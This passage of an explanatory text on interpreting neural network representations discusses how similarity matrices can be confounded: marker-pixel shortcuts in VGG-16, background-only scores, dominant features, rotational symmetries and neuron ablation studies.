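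Li and colleagues suggest that large collision regions may mark places where training data are sparse and the network generalises too far. More data could shrink these regions but would not generally remove them, because they arise from ReLU itself. Smooth activation functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, allow approximate collisions for a similar reason.

### Matching matrices from different features

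A high correlation with human ratings or brain recordings is weaker evidence than it looks. Although neither comes from the network, the correlation compares only how similar the images are to one another, not which features make them similar. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, illustrate this with balloons, light bulbs and dogs. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and have similar shapes, while dogs differ from them in both respects. A system that measures only shininess and one that measures only shape could therefore produce the same similarity matrix.

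Their simplest simulation measures similarity between points in two clusters, using Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. With clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.25, so both measures separate the clusters and the resulting similarity matrices correlate strongly. With clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 apart, but their cosine similarity is 1. The matrices therefore correlate weakly, although neither measure has changed. Two measures that agree on one set of images may thus disagree on another.

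Dujmović and colleagues then produced the same effect in image networks:

1. Train VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and measure how far apart the ten classes are in its last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a pixel position for each class so that the distances between positions follow the distances between classes, with a correlation above 0.90.
3. Mark every image with a single pixel at its class's position, and train another copy of VGG-16 on the marked images.
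4. Correlate the similarity matrices of the two networks.

The second network classified marked images perfectly and unmarked images at about chance, so it had learned to rely on the pixel alone. The first network did not use the pixel. On marked images, the two networks' matrices still correlated almost as strongly as those of two normally trained networks. The correlation was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the class distances, and it was also low on unmarked images.

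The researchers made a match easier by comparing the networks on only 50 images, the five in each class whose activations were closest to the class average. They did this because images of the same CIFAR-10 class often had quite different activations, which is also a reason for caution about same-class tests. With only near-average images included, the matrices mainly reflect the distances between classes, which the pixel positions imitate.

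A later experiment that did not depend on this selection compared networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. It used 3,200 images in eight categories, with a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels as the marker. Networks that had learned to use only the patch's position matched the monkeys' similarity matrix about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the study, reports the test of the difference as t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.384. A p-value this high does not prove that the two matched equally well.

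In these experiments, the researchers chose the marker positions using the matrix they wanted to match, and real photographs are unlikely to have such positions by coincidence. To address this objection, their last experiment used positions based on a simple hierarchy, with animate categories close together and far from inanimate ones, and faces close to other faces. The resulting networks matched recordings from human inferotemporal cortex about as well as a normally trained network did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.647). Random positions gave a significantly worse match.

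This result is a problem for any test that uses a category hierarchy as its reference measure. Dogs and cats resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in kind, and both differ from ships in all three. A score based only on texture could therefore agree with the hierarchy, and perhaps with people's similarity judgments too.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not show whether such confounds explain any published result. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, they argue that current image sets probably contain them. Their case would be much stronger if someone identified one in natural photographs, which have an enormous number of possible features.

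A different defence is that a representation consists only of its similarities. On this view, two systems with the same similarity matrix represent the images in the same way by definition, whatever features they use. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to an earlier form of this idea. One person might think of a dog as low in size and medium in speed, and another as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both systems, but the positions mean different things. The marker networks raise a more practical difficulty. Removing one pixel from each image removed the match, so even someone who accepts the definition must say which images it applies to.

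Neuroscientists such as Nikolaus Kriegeskorte value similarity matrices for a narrower reason, which is that a matrix leaves out which neurons carry the information but preserves much of what a later stage of processing can read from them. Dujmović and colleagues accept this and object only to inferring shared features from the matrices. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) similarly distinguishes comparing the structure of representations across systems from establishing that a system represents a particular feature.

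A researcher has to change the images to find out which feature is responsible. For instance, the test could include both shiny and matt balloons, so that shape and shininess predict different rankings.

### Shared backgrounds

The marker pixel is an artificial shortcut unrelated to the object, yet the networks' similarity matrices resembled those of a normal network only when the pixel was present. A more familiar shortcut, such as the water around a goldfish, could have the same effect. The vehicle detector in Kortylewski and colleagues' occlusion tests depended on real backgrounds when most of the vehicle was hidden.

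A similarity score that depends only on the background can still do well in an ordinary class-pair test. Suppose 90 per cent of goldfish photographs show water and 10 per cent a road, while for lorries the proportions are reversed. The score is 0.6 for any pair with the same background and 0.2 for any other pair. Two photographs of the same class share a background 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two of different classes 18 per cent of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC for separating same-class from different-class pairs would be 0.82.

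Matched-background pairs test whether a similarity score ignores the object in an image by varying the object and the background separately. The researcher cuts goldfish and lorries out of their photographs and pastes each onto both water and roads. A score that ignores the object will be as high for a goldfish and a lorry on the same background as for two goldfish on that background, while a score that gives weight to both will be lower when either the object or the background differs.

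| Object | Background | Background only | Object and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Same | Different | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Different | Same | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Different | Different | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The hardest test compares the two middle rows. Both scores fail it, with an AUC of 0, because a goldfish in water scores closer to a lorry in water than to a goldfish on a road. Comparing only pairs with the same background is an easier test. The background-only score then has an AUC of 0.5, but the mixed score has an AUC of 1, which shows that it responds to the object. A researcher needs both comparisons to tell whether a score ignores the object or merely gives the background more weight.

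Pasting an object onto a new background leaves edges that could affect the activations, as black patches do. Every test image should therefore be a composite, including images of goldfish in water, where the water should come from a different goldfish photograph. The test should also use several photographs of each object and background so that identical pixels don't raise the scores.

### Low scores despite the right information

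The counterexamples so far involve scores that are high for reasons other than semantic similarity. A score can also be low even when the network encodes and uses the relevant information.

A similarity score can miss information that the activations contain when one feature dominates them. Suppose two neurons respond to red and blue with a strength of 10, and two others respond to balls and cubes with a strength of 1. A red ball then has the vector (10, 0, 1, 0), a red cube (10, 0, 0, 1) and a blue ball (0, 10, 1, 0). The red ball's cosine similarity is 0.99 with the red cube and 0.01 with the blue ball. A test of whether the score tracks shape similarity would fail badly, although the next layer can recover the shape perfectly from the last two neurons.

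*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found a related effect in networks that had learned an easy and a hard feature. Two networks computed the same hard function, whether a sum is odd or even, on two sets of features. They looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. The similarity matrices reflected what dominated the activations more than the functions the networks computed.

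Even networks that do exactly the same job can give different scores. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, start with four ReLU neurons that together encode a direction on a circle. The neurons respond most strongly to four directions 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ without losing information, provided that the next layer's weights rotate with it. For two inputs at 0 and 90 degrees, the cosine similarity is

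sin φ · cos φ

When φ = 0, the two inputs activate different neurons and their similarity is 0. When φ = 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons, one of which they share, and their similarity is 0.5. The task does not favour either arrangement.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect with images. They trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated copies of one Japanese character, then compared the networks that ended up with 15 active neurons. The similarity score for two copies 25 degrees apart correlated strongly with how a network's neurons happened to be arranged (0.76), but the quality of the network's reconstructions was almost uncorrelated with that arrangement (0.03).

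The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added, if each still responds to half the circle. For n neurons, where n is a multiple of 4, the largest possible difference in similarity is

(2/n) · tan(π/n)

This difference is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and less than 0.001 for 100. It may still matter in layers with thousands of neurons, because it stays larger when each neuron responds to a narrow range, and some kinds of training left only four neurons effectively in use. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the similarity matrices of ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 changed when an image was rotated. They do not claim that the rotated representations in these networks are equivalent, since treating an upside-down object differently may help a classifier.

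### Removing neurons

Similarity scores are correlational. They show that activations vary with image content, but not that the network uses this variation to produce its answer. For example, a neuron could respond to every fin but have zero weight on all its connections to the next layer. It would raise the similarity score of any two images that show fins without affecting the output.

Ablation tests whether a network uses particular neurons by switching them off and measuring what changes. Meyes and colleagues did this with small networks trained on three datasets, removing half the units in a layer at random. In the network trained on Japanese characters, ablation in the first convolutional layer reduced accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one class but only 0.4 points for another. The misclassified images no longer formed separate clusters in the output layer, and most of them belonged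 to the class that had lost the most accuracy.

In the hidden layers, however, images had about as many neighbours of their own class as before the damage. One reason may be that the measure averages over all ten classes, which makes a change in a single class hard to see. But the activations for different classes can also stay separate while the network mislabels the images. Suppose a network labels an image "goldfish" when the sum of two neurons' activations exceeds 4, and "lorry" otherwise. The first neuron's activation is 3 for goldfish and 1 for lorries, and the second's is 2 for every image. The sums are 5 for goldfish and 3 for lorries, so the network labels both correctly. Removing the second neuron lowers the sums to 3 and 1, so the network labels both "lorry". The Euclidean distance between their activation vectors is 2 before and after, so a score based on it would not detect the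 damage, whereas cosine similarity would rise from 0.87 to 1.

The example also shows why an ablation that causes errors does not identify the neurons that represent meaning. The second neuron has the same value for every image, so it contains no information about goldfish, but the network depends on it. Ablation can also miss neurons that do represent meaning. If two neurons both respond to fins and either is enough for the right answer, removing one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant when tested alone.

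Meyes and colleagues compared three ways of finding the neurons that matter for a class: how active they are, how selectively they respond to it, and how much accuracy falls without them. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_else) / (μ_max + μ_else)

where μ_max is a neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ_else its average for the others. A neuron that averages 6 for trousers and 2 for other clothing has a selectivity of 0.5. The three methods picked out different groups of neurons, and removing some units even improved accuracy for one class. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a neuron's role. They also note that removing one unit cannot show whether it is important by itself or as part of a longer path through the network.

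Switching neurons off can create an activation vector that no image would cause, so the errors may partly reflect this unnatural state, much as a black patch adds a new feature to an image. Bleher avoids this by changing the input until the chosen neurons are inactive. However, this also changes the activations of other neurons, and in the quadrant networks the altered inputs moved towards neighbouring quadrants.

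An ablation could test a similarity score more directly. Each neuron adds xᵢyᵢ/(‖x‖ · ‖y‖) to the cosine similarity of two images, so a researcher can find the neurons that contribute most to the similarity between tench photographs and least to the similarity between tench and lorries. If removing those neurons reduces accuracy for tench more than removing equally active neurons chosen at random, the network uses what the score measures. The neurons might still respond to the angler holding the fish, so the test should include photographs of tench without anglers and anglers without tench.
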